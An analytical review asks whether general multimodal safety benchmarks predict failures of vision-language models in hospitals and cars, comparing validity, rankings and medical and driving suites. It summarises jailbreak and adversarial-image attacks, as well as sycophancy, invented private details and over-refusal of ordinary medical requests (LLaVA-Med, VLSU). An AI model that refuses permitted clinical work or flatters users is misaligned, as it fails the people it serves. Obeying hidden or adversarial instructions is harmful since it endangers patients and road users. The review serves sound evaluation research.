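# Whether general multimodal safety benchmarks predict failures in clinical and driving deployments

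## What would it mean for a safety benchmark to predict a failure?

A vision-language model (VLM) is an AI system that takes images and text as input and produces text. Researchers compare VLMs using general safety suites such as MultiTrust-X, which are collections of tests that score any VLM on several dimensions of trustworthiness, including truthfulness, robustness, toxicity, fairness and privacy. Hospitals and vehicle makers use AI to interpret images in settings where an error can injure someone, such as marking suspicious areas on an X-ray or steering a car by camera. Whether a score on a general suite helps predict how those systems fail is an empirical question.

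### Models and scores

A typical VLM has three parts. A vision encoder divides the image into patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers. A small network, called the connector or projector, converts each list into the format the language model uses for words. The language model then takes the converted patches and the user's question as one sequence and writes an answer. In the design that *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026) describes, the language model learned from text alone and handles the patches exactly as if they were words. *LLaVA-OneVision-1.5* (2025) describes an openly released model with the same three parts.

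A multimodal model can give a wrong answer because its image encoder loses a detail, such as a faint shadow on a lung, or because its language model writes a plausible report from the wording of the question and makes little use of the image. One way to check for the second fault is a "blind" run, in which the model gets the same question without the image. *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* pairs each test with a blind run.

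A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a rule for marking the answers. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, write the score of a model f as its average error over n items:

R̂(f) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here xᵢ is an item, yᵢ its correct answer, and ℓ the rule that turns the difference between answer and output into an error. Many safety items have no single correct answer, so a second AI model judges whether the reply was acceptable. The average is a fair estimate of performance on new items if the model has not trained on the test items and there are enough of them, drawn independently from one population. The patients of a particular hospital are a different population, so the formula does not estimate the model's performance on them.

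### Two meanings of "safety"

Many benchmark designers consider a model safe if it does not produce harmful content. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) presents one such benchmark, from the industry association MLCommons. It sends a chatbot 12,000 text prompts in 12 categories, including violent crime, hate, privacy and specialised advice, and a panel of AI models decides whether each reply breaks the rules. Under those rules, annotators do not judge the accuracy of medical answers. Advice passes if it comes with a disclaimer, so a wrong dose can pass if the reply mentions consulting a doctor, and a correct dose fails if it doesn't. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that their list of hazards "was not developed for assessing the risk of actual harm." AI researchers also use "safety" more broadly. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (2026) distinguishes harmful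 content from resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that try to get round a model's refusals) and from harm a model causes when using tools.

Engineers of medical devices and cars use "safety" to mean something else, roughly the absence of injury. The international risk-management standard for medical devices (ISO, 2019) defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment, and risk as the combination of the probability of that harm and its severity. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) compares vehicle standards that define safety as the absence of unreasonable risk. One of them, ISO 26262, limits harm to physical injury. A companion standard (ISO, 2022) extends this to vehicles in which nothing has broken but whose specification or performance is inadequate for the road. Koopman and Widen consider even these definitions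 too narrow, because a robotaxi that stops to avoid a crash can delay a fire engine without hitting anyone.

The two meanings overlap in places. A model that invents objects in holiday photographs has the same truthfulness problem as one that invents a fracture, though the second error can harm a patient. But injury depends on what people use a system for and under what conditions, and general benchmark suites are designed to leave both unspecified.

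### Three kinds of validity

Construct validity is whether a test measures the property it is named after. AI researchers borrowed the term from psychologists, who have long had to defend tests of things nobody can observe directly, such as depression. AI benchmarks often have weak construct validity. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) describes a review of 445 language-model benchmarks in which more than half used a contested definition of their subject or did not define it.

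*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) tested 53 language models on 56 benchmarks to see whether benchmarks on the same subject ranked the models in the same order. The rankings agreed fairly consistently for capabilities such as reasoning, but agreement was often weak and sometimes negative for refusal, bias and the detection of unsafe content. A shared marking format, such as multiple choice or a judge model, predicted agreement between two benchmarks better than a shared subject did. Accuracy scores on BBQ, a popular bias test, tracked reasoning benchmarks more closely than they tracked other bias tests. The paper does not conclude that the safety benchmarks were badly built, since a word like "bias" may cover several unrelated things. Either way, two fairness tests can favour different models, which is awkward for a buyer.

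External validity is whether a result holds for other data, users and settings. *Position* (2025), which treats AI evaluation as a social science measurement problem, argues that researchers must check validity again each time they use a test in a new context. Moving from internet photographs to mammograms is a change of context.

A score has predictive validity if it forecasts a later, separately measured outcome. *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity* (Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from psychology, in which researchers compared answers to a depression questionnaire's item about suicide with later suicide attempts and deaths. For AI, the outcomes would be missed tumours or collisions. Even strong agreement among benchmarks cannot replace comparing scores with such outcomes.

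Several stages separate a general suite from an injury. A sector suite applies the general dimensions to medical or driving images. A job test has the model do the work itself, such as recommending care for a real case or driving a route in simulation. The last two stages are use by people and recorded incidents. Freiesleben and Zezulka compare an inference across such stages to a bridge of several spans, where the conclusion can fail if one span fails, even if the others hold.

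### Ranking, rate and kind

"Predicts failure" can mean three things. A hospital choosing between two assistants needs to rank them by safety. A regulator deciding whether either should be on sale needs its failure rate, the share of cases in which it will fail. Safeguard designers need to know the kind of failure to expect.

Evidence for one of these claims may not support another. The best-studied case is ImageNet, a benchmark in which models name the object in a photograph. Freiesleben and Zezulka describe how researchers rebuilt it by following the original procedure and retested well-known models. The models did about 11% to 14% worse on the new pictures, but their ranking stayed the same. Other image-classification tests also showed large drops in accuracy and stable rankings. So ImageNet supports a claim about rankings but not one about rates.

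*Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2026) defines the error in a rate claim as R_D(f) − R_B(f), performance in deployment minus performance on the benchmark. The paper attributes part of this gap to differences between test conversations and real ones, which a better benchmark can reduce. It attributes the rest to what people do with the answers, which no benchmark can measure.

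Models' rankings on a benchmark do not always carry over to real cases either. Alaa and colleagues tested language models on MedQA, a set of questions from the US medical licensing exam. They then matched each question to ten real patient notes in which a doctor had recorded the same drug or diagnosis, and tested the models on those. The results illustrate all three claims in one small table, but they are weak evidence about current VLMs because the models are old and text-only, and MedQA measures knowledge.

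| Model | Exam accuracy (rank) | Real-case accuracy (rank) | Real-case accuracy where the exam answer was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| PMY MedLlama | 75% (1) | 36% (4.5) | 45% |
| GPT-4 | 71% (2) | 28% (6) | 29% |
| JSL MedLlama | 61% (3) | 37% (3) | 49% |
| Chimera Llama | 60% (4) | 45% (2) | 48% |
| Biomerge | 57% (5) | 36% (4.5) | 49% |
| Llama 3 | 54% (6) | 48% (1) | 56% |
| Orpomed | 49% (7) | 24% (7) | 38% |

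The rate claim fails, since accuracy drops between exam and clinic by 6 percentage points for Llama 3 and by 43 for GPT-4. The last column is relevant to the claim about kind. Its figures would approach 100% if exam answers showed which cases a model could handle. They are 1 to 14 points above overall real-case accuracy, so exam answers provide some information about this, but not much. The matching may be partly responsible, because two cases that share a diagnosis can differ in every other way.

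### Rank correlation and range restriction

The usual measure for a ranking claim is Spearman's rank correlation, written ρ (rho). Rank the n models on both measures, take the difference dᵢ between each model's two ranks, and compute

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ dᵢ² / (n(n² − 1))

A value of 1 means the two orders are the same, −1 means one is the reverse of the other, and a value near 0 means they are unrelated. Tied models share the average rank, which makes the formula slightly inexact. In the table above, the squared differences add up to 57.5, so ρ = 1 − 345/336, or about −0.03. Alaa and colleagues call the relation between exam and real cases "modest", which seems generous, because the exam did not help to order these seven models. This is partly because GPT-4 often gave no answer on the real notes.

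Seven models is also a very small sample. Without Orpomed, which came last on both measures, ρ weakens to about −0.64. A single weak model can make a correlation much stronger, which is part of a wider problem called range restriction. Differences between very good and very poor models are large and show up on almost any test. Among similar models, the real differences are small and chance accounts for more of the variation in scores, so the correlation usually weakens even if the test is sound. Height matters in basketball, for example, but it is a poor predictor of who scores within a professional league. Buyers face the same problem because they mostly choose among strong models. For a related reason, Desai and colleagues left out four benchmarks on which the best model barely beat the median one.

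Comparing a wide range of models creates the opposite problem. Large recent models beat small old ones at nearly everything, so two unrelated tests can correlate because both reflect general ability. Gevers and Daelemans (2026) controlled for this in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*. They tested 23 text models with 1 to 72 billion parameters and compared their scores on common-sense benchmarks to their performance on eight applied language tasks. They removed the part of each score that model size, model family and unrelated benchmarks could explain, and also tried to predict the results of held-out model families. The common-sense scores added clear and consistent information for two of the eight tasks, and less consistent gains for some others. Without similar controls, a correlation between safety scores and deployment failures may reflect only general ability.

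### The systems in use

Some medical imaging software is a single-purpose classifier, which takes one type of image and returns a flag or a probability for one finding, such as a collapsed lung. Newer devices start from a foundation model, a broadly trained network that developers adapt to particular tasks. DeepHealth announced US clearance for one such device in September 2026. According to Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (2026), the device detects and locates four categories of abnormality on chest X-rays, and its underlying model already analyses more than 2.8 million examinations a year in Europe. Clinicians can also consult general assistants, chatbots that answer typed questions and may accept images. Raman and colleagues discuss one study in which health workers used a language model to help decide whom to test for conditions such as malaria.

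*Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) surveys the main research designs for driving. A modular system has separate components for perceiving the scene, predicting how others will move, planning a path and controlling the vehicle. An end-to-end network learns to turn sensor data directly into a steering command or a planned path. Some recent systems include a VLM. Waymo's EMMA, for instance, takes camera images with route and text prompts and writes its driving plan as text. It is harder to establish which design a given car on the road uses, and the survey leaves out proprietary systems with too little technical detail to compare.

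A general suite sends a model a prompt and marks the written reply, which rules out most of these systems.

| System | Output | Can a general suite test it? |
|---|---|---|
| Single-purpose imaging classifier | Flag or probability | No |
| Detection device built on a foundation model | Marks on an image | No, unless it also answers questions |
| General assistant used by clinicians | Text | Yes |
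| Modular driving system | Vehicle controls | No |
| End-to-end driving network | Controls or a planned path | No |
| Driving system with a VLM | Text, a planned path or controls | Only the VLM, if it still answers free questions |

Even in the last row, a suite score may not describe the deployed model. Some developers use language only during training, and others start from a general VLM and retrain it to drive, so a score for the original model predates that retraining. The systems marked "No" have no suite score, so a prediction could only mean that weaknesses in one group of models predict accidents with another.

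### Sorting recorded failures

Checking predictions about the kind of failure requires comparing real incidents with what the suites test. We do this using four coverage classes, each illustrated here with an invented example.

- **Measured by a general suite.** A clinician uploads a chest X-ray and the assistant describes a pacemaker that is not there. General suites test whether models report objects that are missing from a picture.
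- **Related to something measured.** A car's VLM misreads a speed sign half covered in snow. A suite may test robustness on degraded photographs, but not on road signs at driving speed.
- **Unmeasured.** A driving system identifies a cyclist correctly and brakes a second too late. Suites that mark written answers have no item for the timing of a brake.
- **Not a property of the model.** Hospital software files a correct finding under the wrong patient's name.

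Placing an incident in one of these classes is our editorial judgement, based on the published account, and the classes themselves don't come from any standard. Others could classify some incidents differently. For example, someone who considers robustness a single general trait would count the snow-covered sign as measured. Incident reports are also often short, and a collision that looks like late braking may turn out, once investigators have the logs, to have begun with the system failing to detect a cyclist.

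## What do general multimodal safety suites measure?

MultiTrust-X is one of the broadest general suites. It has 32 tasks and about 23,000 image-text pairs from 28 datasets, 20 of them adapted from earlier work and eight built from scratch. *MultiTrust* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested 21 models with the first version. *Unveiling Trust in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) extended it to 30 models and compared eight methods for making VLMs more trustworthy.

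### Five dimensions and two kinds of risk

The tasks fall under five dimensions, each with two sub-dimensions.

| Dimension | Sub-dimension | Example of a task |
|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | Inherent deficiency | Say whether an object is in the picture, and where |
| Truthfulness | Misguided mistakes | Answer a question that contains a false statement |
| Robustness | Unfamiliar inputs | Describe a cartoon or a sketch |
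| Robustness | Deliberate attack | Describe a photograph containing noise designed to mislead |
| Safety | Toxicity | Decline to describe pornographic or violent images |
| Safety | Jailbreaking | Refuse a harmful request that appears as text inside an image |
| Fairness | Stereotypes | Disagree with a stereotype about a group |
| Fairness | Bias and preference | Decline to choose between two pictured options |
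| Privacy | Awareness | Recognise that a picture contains private information |
| Privacy | Leakage | Decline to repeat a password from earlier in the conversation |

"Safety" is one of five dimensions here and is used in the narrower sense of avoiding harmful content. The sub-dimensions most relevant to injury are under truthfulness and robustness, because a model that misreads a picture could also misread a medical scan.

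Zhang and colleagues also distinguish two kinds of risk. Multimodal risks come from the image itself, as with an optical illusion or a tampered photograph. Cross-modal impacts occur when an image changes a model's answer to a question that needs only text. To measure these impacts, the researchers ask a text question on its own and then repeat it with an image attached. Some images relate to the question, while others are unrelated, such as random noise, blocks of colour or ordinary photographs.

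In one such test, the conversation contains several people's passwords and an instruction to keep them secret, and the user then asks for one. The model LLaVA-NeXT refused 51% of the time with text alone, 26% with an irrelevant image and 1.5% with a related one. For MiniGPT-4-L2, the refusal rates were 100%, 67% and 24%. Such a drop could matter in a hospital, where a clinician might upload a scan into a conversation that already contains a patient's details.

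Zhang and colleagues found that attaching images to text jailbreak attempts made most models harder to jailbreak, though the success rate of attacks on CogVLM rose from 6% to more than 30%. *Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) extends this line of work to moral judgement and newer models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash.

### From answers to a single score

Tasks with a fixed set of answers are usually scored by accuracy. For open answers, a classifier or GPT-4 judges the response. The wording of the judge's instructions makes a large difference. On one set of image questions, GPT-4's marks correlated at 0.91 with human marks after Zhang and colleagues rewrote the instructions, compared with 0.62 for an older judge, GPT-3.5, using the original instructions.

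In one fairness task, the model judges people's professional competence from photographs, and a statistical test checks whether its judgements depend on attributes such as gender or age. The score is the test's p-value, with higher values counting as fairer. But a p-value depends on the number of photographs as well as the size of the bias, so it is a poor measure of how biased a model is.

The researchers convert every result to a scale from 0 to 100. For a jailbreaking task, the formula is

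task score = ½ × [(100 − attack success rate) + refusal rate]

On the task that hides harmful requests in images, attacks on InternLM-XC2 succeeded 13.67% of the time and the model refused 50% of the time, which gives a score of about 68. A model that refused everything would score 100. Refusal rates count towards the results of 11 of the 32 tasks. Refusing is the right response to a request for help with fraud, but it is a failure when a radiologist asks about a scan.

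The overall score is the plain average of the ten sub-dimension scores. GPT-4-Vision came first with 78.28 and mPLUG-Owl last with 39.91. Similar averages can hide large differences on individual sub-dimensions. GLM-4v-9B scored 63.90 overall and Qwen2-VL-Chat 63.28, and on eight sub-dimensions they were within six points of each other. But under deliberate attack, GLM-4v-9B scored 71 and Qwen2-VL-Chat 39, while on bias and preference GLM-4v-9B scored 38 and Qwen2-VL-Chat 70. A buyer worried about tampered images would want GLM-4v-9B, but the overall scores would barely help them identify it.

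Averages in text-only suites can also hide a low score on one component. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM Safety Benchmark* (2025) lists results on HELM Safety, a suite from Stanford. Grok-4 averaged 0.84 out of 1, with at least 0.92 on four of the five components but 0.40 on HarmBench, which tests whether a model helps with harmful requests.

### Scans and road scenes inside the suite

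One of MultiTrust's robustness tasks uses 1,041 pictures from unusual sources, including MRI and CT scans, X-rays, satellite images and views from vehicles. Each comes with a question about its main content or about what to do in response, and GPT-4 scores the answer in steps of 25 points. The 21 models averaged 39.8 on MRI, 44.9 on CT and 35.9 on driving. They named the main object in cartoons, sketches and similar pictures 88% of the time, but that task was easier and was scored differently. Zhang and colleagues conclude that VLMs lack robustness in medical and in-vehicle imaging and that errors there could be disastrous.

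Scans and road scenes together account for less than 2% of the overall score if the robustness tasks carry equal weight, as the safety tasks do.

Zhang and colleagues do not report how closely the overall ranking of models matches their rankings on questions about medical scans and driving, but this can be calculated from the published tables. Across the 21 models, the rank correlation between overall score and average score on MRI and CT is about 0.17. For driving it is about 0.38, but it falls to about 0.03 among the 18 models left after removing GPT-4-Vision, Claude 3 and Qwen-VL-Plus, which are the top three both overall and on driving. mPLUG-Owl had the lowest overall score but came fourth on driving.

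This is weak evidence about today's systems, because the models date from 2024 or earlier and answering a question about a road photograph is very different from driving. Still, the images, questions and judge all came from one research team, and a buyer could have learned little from the general score about how the models would handle these pictures.

Refusals complicate the comparison further. GPT-4-Vision often declined to answer questions about X-rays, so the researchers averaged its results over the other image types. That average was the highest score on the task. A hospital would probably count those refusals as failures.

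### What a 21-point gain consists of

Zhang and colleagues also used the suite to improve a model. They started with LLaVA-1.5-7B, a small open VLM that scored 48.45, and VLGuard, a set of 2,000 training examples, most of which show a model refusing a harmful request. They had GPT-4o write reasoning to go before each answer, trained the model on the expanded examples, and then replaced its vision encoder with one trained to withstand attacks. The new model scored 69.66, the highest of any open model in the comparison.

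| Sub-dimension | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inherent deficiency | 54.06 | 41.73 | −12.33 |
| Misguided mistakes | 48.41 | 32.63 | −15.78 |
| Unfamiliar inputs | 74.12 | 59.83 | −14.29 |
| Deliberate attack | 28.45 | 76.04 | +47.59 |
| Toxicity | 58.02 | 77.91 | +19.89 |
| Jailbreaking | 37.37 | 98.97 | +61.60 |
| Stereotypes | 70.57 | 87.18 | +16.61 |
| Bias and preference | 38.49 | 79.31 | +40.82 |
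| Privacy awareness | 48.27 | 50.63 | +2.36 |
| Privacy leakage | 26.78 | 92.36 | +65.58 |
| **Average** | **48.45** | **69.66** | **+21.21** |

Four sub-dimensions (leakage, jailbreaking, deliberate attack, and bias and preference) account for slightly more than the whole gain. Scores on the three that depend most on seeing a picture correctly each fell by 12 to 16 points. Zhang and colleagues attribute part of the loss to the new encoder, since encoders that resist attacks tend to pass on less visual detail. Refusal training also made the model apologize unnecessarily. After ordinary training on VLGuard, it often began its replies with "I'm sorry", even when the user had only asked it to identify a risk in a picture.

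A hospital using the improved model as an assistant could reasonably expect it to disclose fewer personal details and be harder to fool with a doctored image. The gain is no evidence that the model would read scans better, and the falls in other scores are some evidence that it might read them worse. The same applies to road scenes, where the model must notice fine details such as a distant pedestrian and must always give an answer. The size of the effect is unclear because the score for unfamiliar inputs combines scans and road scenes with cartoons and a text task.

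Another version, trained with 10,000 ordinary examples added and the original encoder kept, scored 54.45 on inherent deficiency, about the same as the starting model, but only 66.29 overall. Selecting by the overall average would therefore favor the other version, despite its weaker perception.

None of the eight existing methods in the comparison improved every dimension either. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports the same pattern in other recent studies, where training to improve one dimension of responsible AI consistently made others worse.

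### Trustworthiness and general ability

Zhang and colleagues compared their overall trustworthiness scores with two general benchmarks of multimodal ability and found a correlation of 0.69. They call this moderate and emphasise how limited the link is, since some open models matched the proprietary ones on ability but did much worse on trustworthiness. A hospital therefore cannot assume that the most capable model is the safest.

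An earlier study seems to disagree. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, argue that many safety benchmarks largely measure general ability, which lets developers present ordinary progress as progress on safety. They gave each of 26 chat models a capability score, calculated from 12 benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning. If B is the table of standardised results, with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, the score of model i is

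capability score = (B · PC₁)ᵢ

The first principal component, PC₁, is the weighted combination of benchmark scores on which the models differ most. It accounted for about 71% of the variation in the results. The researchers then calculated the rank correlation between the models' PC₁ scores and their scores on each safety benchmark.

Scores on about half of the safety benchmarks correlated strongly with capability. The correlation was 0.81 for TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. Among image classifiers, accuracy on ordinary photographs had a correlation of 0.98 with accuracy on a set of naturally difficult ones. More capable models tended to be slightly less resistant to jailbreaks, with correlations between −0.28 and −0.43. They also tended to be more sycophantic, meaning more likely to repeat a user's opinion back to them.

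The two papers are more compatible than they look, partly because they describe correlations differently. Ren and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.675 between capability benchmarks, and they call a correlation low only if it is below 0.40. By that standard 0.69 is high, although the two studies used different models and correlation formulas. The range of models probably also raises the 0.69, because the 30 VLMs include early ones that were weak at everything.

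Averaging explains the rest of the difference. MultiTrust-X combines tests that track capability, such as object recognition, with tests that do not, such as jailbreaking, so its average falls in between. Its results show a similar split. Truthfulness, toxicity and privacy awareness were correlated with one another, possibly because all three require a model to perceive images accurately, while most other sub-dimensions were only weakly correlated.

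More recent results also differ by the type of safety measured. *VMDT* (Potter, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models that answer questions about video. Within a model family, larger models generally hallucinated less and withstood attacks better, but they also showed stronger stereotypes and posed greater privacy risks. Safety on harmful content had no relation to size. Size is only a rough proxy for capability, so this does not fully repeat the 2024 analysis. Desai and colleagues found that accuracy on the bias test BBQ tracks reasoning, which also fits. Ren and colleagues had found a correlation of 0.77 for BBQ questions that contain enough information to answer, and −0.37 for those that do not.

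Individual models can depart from the trend. *AI Safety Newsletter #66*, from the Center for AI Safety, which also produced much of the 2024 study, describes Gemini 3 Pro as the strongest system on nearly all general capability benchmarks at its release but behind its rivals on safety. Conversely, *SaFeR-VLM* (2025) reports that a 7-billion-parameter model trained to reason about safety beat GPT-5-mini by 6.5 points and Gemini 2.5 Flash by 16.8 points on the average of six image-safety benchmarks.

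The perception tests in a general safety suite are the most likely to help predict clinical or driving failures, but an ordinary capability benchmark may provide much the same information. The tests that add new information mostly cover refusals and misuse, which are less obviously related to failures such as missing a tumour or braking late.

### Newer suites and newer models

Video suites are closer to driving than suites of still photographs, since a driver has to follow how a scene changes. VMDT, a video suite, covers five dimensions similar to those of MultiTrust-X. The 19 models that answer questions about videos all had overall scores between 65.3 and 72.7, so this score barely distinguishes them. Scores on particular skills were more informative, with accuracy averaging around 35% on questions about spatial relations and about the order of events.

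VMDT also includes 200 driving clips, but only to test privacy. The model has to infer the state, city and postal code from each clip, and correct answers lower its privacy score. Larger models were more accurate and so scored worse. This scoring makes sense for a chatbot that could help someone find a stranger's home, but a car needs to identify its location, so the same ability would count in its favour.

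Suites from 2026 mostly examine harmful content in more detail. *MME-Safety* (Shi, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on items labelled by risk scenario, severity of harm, and how well the text and the image each conceal that harm. *MCBench* (2026) covers models that process images, audio and speech together, and *DailySafe* (2026) covers everyday multi-turn conversations. *EviSafe* (2026) is a suite for evidence-grounded safety evaluation.

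Some of this work also measures excessive caution. *VLSU* (Palaskar, 2026) reports that changing the instructions given to Gemini 1.5 cut the rate at which it wrongly blocked borderline content from 62.4% to 10.4%, but also cut its refusals of unsafe content from 90.8% to 53.9%. Medical images can be borderline in this sense because they may show nudity or wounds, so a hospital's choice of instructions could affect both kinds of error.

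Frontier models now do well on many standard tests, but their results under attack are uneven. *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, January 2026) scored five leading models on safety with image-and-text prompts. GPT-5.2 scored 92% on standard benchmarks, Qwen3-VL and Gemini 3 Pro about 83%, and Grok 4.1 Fast 68%. Under image-and-text attacks, GPT-5.2 rose to 97% and Gemini 3 Pro fell to 75%. Under text-only attacks, GPT-5.2 had the highest score, at only 54%. The abstract states that all models got substantially worse under attack, which is true of the text results but not of every image-and-text result.

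MLCommons found a more consistent drop with its AILuminate Jailbreak benchmark, which uses both text and images. All 39 models it tested did worse under attack than in normal use.

A newer model can be less safe than its predecessor. *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026) reports that attacks on Google's open Gemma models succeeded more often against Gemma 3 than against Gemma 2. The success rate was 33.7% for Gemma 3 and 12.3% for Gemma 4. Gemma 3 was the first Gemma generation to accept images, and the study suggests, but does not establish, that adding image input disrupted earlier safety training. If it did, adding vision to a text model that has passed safety tests is a reason to test it again.

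### What the suites are for, and who relies on them

The best argument for general suites is that the problems they test for matter in themselves, whether or not the results predict diagnostic errors. People use a general assistant for almost anything, so its developer cannot test every use and has good reason to check for problems that could arise in any of them. Hospital staff and drivers, like anyone else, can ask for dangerous advice or expose private information. A suite can reveal weaknesses in how a model handles such cases before release and at little expense, and it lets outsiders compare models on the same questions.

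Publishers sometimes suggest that their benchmarks have broader relevance. MLCommons, for example, introduces its jailbreak benchmark by citing the use of language models in healthcare and transport. Jailbreaks are a legitimate concern where someone might attack such a system, but most diagnostic errors and road accidents do not involve one.

Developers report tests on similar subjects in their system cards, the documents that describe a new model's abilities and risks. Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos 5.1 covers requests that fall under its usage policy, user wellbeing, and bias and integrity. The model rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive subjects, but it responded badly to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. Some of these tests are the company's own, such as the test of political even-handedness, with 1,350 pairs of requests, that Anthropic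 describes for Claude Sonnet 5.5. A hospital may therefore be unable to compare two developers' results directly.

Developers of moderation software also use public test sets. *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (2026) reports results on VLGuard and another public set, MM-SafetyBench, for a model that screens text and images for harmful content. Such screening is close to what those sets were built to measure.

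Outside organisations use the scores to compare companies. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, includes HELM Safety and a second text suite among its indicators. Its *Indicator Stanfords HELM AIR Benchmark* (2025) reports scores on the second suite ranging from 0.40 for Grok-4 to 0.93 for GPT-5. The same two models scored 0.84 and 0.98 on HELM Safety, so the apparent gap between companies depends heavily on the choice of suite.

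General tests also have a legal role in the European Union. Under Article 55 of the AI Act, providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" must evaluate them using standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. The providers' technical documentation must describe the evaluations and their results. The Act does not name a required suite, so results from a suite such as MultiTrust-X could be part of the evidence of compliance but would not be enough to establish it.

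Ma and colleagues include the AI Act in a "compliance" score, but the score measures how models respond to text prompts, not whether a provider has met its legal duties. Those duties apply to the general-purpose model, while a company that turns the model into a diagnostic device has to satisfy the EU's separate medical device rules, which require evidence about the device's intended use.

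## Do medical and driving versions of the suites give the same picture?

CARES, for medicine, and AutoTrust, for driving, are 2024 suites that test models under the same five headings as MultiTrust-X. Both compare general VLMs with specialist models, which developers have trained further on images from one field. In AutoTrust, the general models beat the driving specialists on overall trustworthiness. The CARES results were more mixed, with a medical specialist giving the most accurate answers and the general models doing better at recognising their own errors and protecting privacy.

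### Five headings, different tests

The headings come from research on text-only language models, which is also where Zhang and colleagues got the five dimensions of MultiTrust-X. *CARES* (Xia, Chen and colleagues, 2024) is a medical suite of about 41,000 question-answer pairs on 18,000 images, covering 16 types of image and 27 regions of the body. Xia, Chen and colleagues turned the labels in seven existing datasets into questions. For instance, a close-up of a mole and its diagnosis became a multiple-choice question about the type of lesion. They used GPT-4 to turn written X-ray reports into open-ended questions.

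*AutoTrust* (Hua, Gao and colleagues, 2024) describes CARES as the work closest to it and uses the same method to test whether a model can identify its own wrong answers. Its suite has more than 18,000 questions on over 10,000 scenes from eight driving datasets. Each question uses a single picture from a car's front camera.

The last column below is a judgement about whether a failed item looks like something that could harm a patient or road user.

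| Dimension | General (MultiTrust-X) | Medical (CARES) | Driving (AutoTrust) | Resembles a harm in the sector? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | Report what is in a picture; reject false premises | Identify a finding; say whether the answer is certain | Identify and count road users; say whether the answer is certain | Yes, in both |
| Robustness | Cartoons, sketches, misleading noise | Noisy scans; types of scan missing from training | Fog, snow, night, accidents; questions in other languages | Yes, except for the translated questions |
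| Safety | Toxic content, jailbreaks | Requests to hide or exaggerate disease; rude replies; needless refusals | Misleading noise, false hints, orders such as ignoring a traffic light | Partly, since most items need someone to mislead the model |
| Fairness | Stereotypes, preferences between people | Accuracy by patient's age, sex and race | Accuracy by pedestrian's or driver's age, sex and race | Yes for patients and pedestrians, less so for drivers |
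| Privacy | Recognise private details; keep passwords secret | Decline to give marital status or social security number | Decline to describe people, number plates or locations | A real harm, but not an injury |

The suites can classify the same test differently. MultiTrust-X counts noise designed to mislead a model under robustness and false statements in the question under truthfulness, while AutoTrust counts both under safety. Their "safety" scores therefore measure largely different abilities. *VSF-Med* (2025), a later framework for medical VLMs, includes unsafe clinical recommendations in its definition of safety, which is closer to what a hospital would mean by the word.

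AutoTrust also shares a problem with the video suite VMDT, because both give better privacy scores to models that do not reveal a car's location.

### CARES: accurate specialists, cautious generalists

Xia and colleagues tested four medical models and two general ones, all small by current standards.

| Model | Type | Accuracy without an attack | Uncertainty accuracy | Refused jailbreaks | Refused private questions |
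|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Med | Medical | 40% | 38% | 30% | 3% |
| MedVInT | Medical | 39% | 33% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | General | 34% | 51% | 5% | 10% |
| LLaVA-v1.6 | General | 32% | 42% | 1% | 14% |
| Med-Flamingo | Medical | 29% | 34% | 0% | 1% |
| RadFM | Medical | 28% | 36% | 1% | 0% |

The general models came in the middle on accuracy, with two specialists above them and two below. They led on uncertainty accuracy, which the researchers measured by asking each model whether it was sure of the answer it had just given:

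uncertainty accuracy = (right and sure + wrong and unsure) / all answers

LLaVA-Med resisted more jailbreaks than any other model, but it also declined up to 90% of ordinary requests for medical advice. Models that answered questions about private information mostly made up their answers, because an X-ray does not show details such as whether a patient is married.

On fairness, models were generally most accurate for patients aged 40 to 60 and less accurate for elderly patients. Accuracy differed less between men and women, except on heart CT and skin images.

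Xia and colleagues tested robustness only on the medical models, because the tests required knowing what each model was trained on. Adding noise to chest X-rays cut LLaVA-Med's accuracy by 19 points to 57%, and it declined to answer only 6% of the time. Two models trained on radiology almost never declined questions about unfamiliar types of image, such as retinal photographs, even though the prompt invited them to say "I don't know". A similar failure could plausibly happen in a clinic if someone uploaded the wrong kind of image and got a confident answer.

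A later medical study, *To Agree or To Be Right?* (Aranya and Desai, 2026), also found that models that do well on one dimension can do badly on another. It tested three general and three medical models. The models least prone to hallucination were the most sycophantic when a user objected to their answers. The model that best resisted pressure hallucinated more than any of the medical models. Aranya and Desai combine grounding, resistance to pressure and calibration using a geometric mean, which penalises a single bad result more than a plain average does. Scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 have a plain average of 0.63 but a geometric mean of 0.43.

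### AutoTrust: general models in front

Hua and colleagues compared two general models with four driving specialists. They report that GPT-4o-mini and LLaVA-v1.6 were the two most trustworthy overall.

| Model | Type | Parameters | Accuracy, fixed answers | GPT-4o's mark, open answers | Uncertainty accuracy | Accuracy in unusual conditions | Refused to describe people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
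| GPT-4o-mini | General | Undisclosed | 56% | 98 | 53% | 63% | 98% |
| LLaVA-v1.6 | General | 7.6 billion | 54% | 95 | 54% | 66% | 31% |
| Dolphins | Driving | 9 billion | 51% | 76 | 57% | 60% | 0% |
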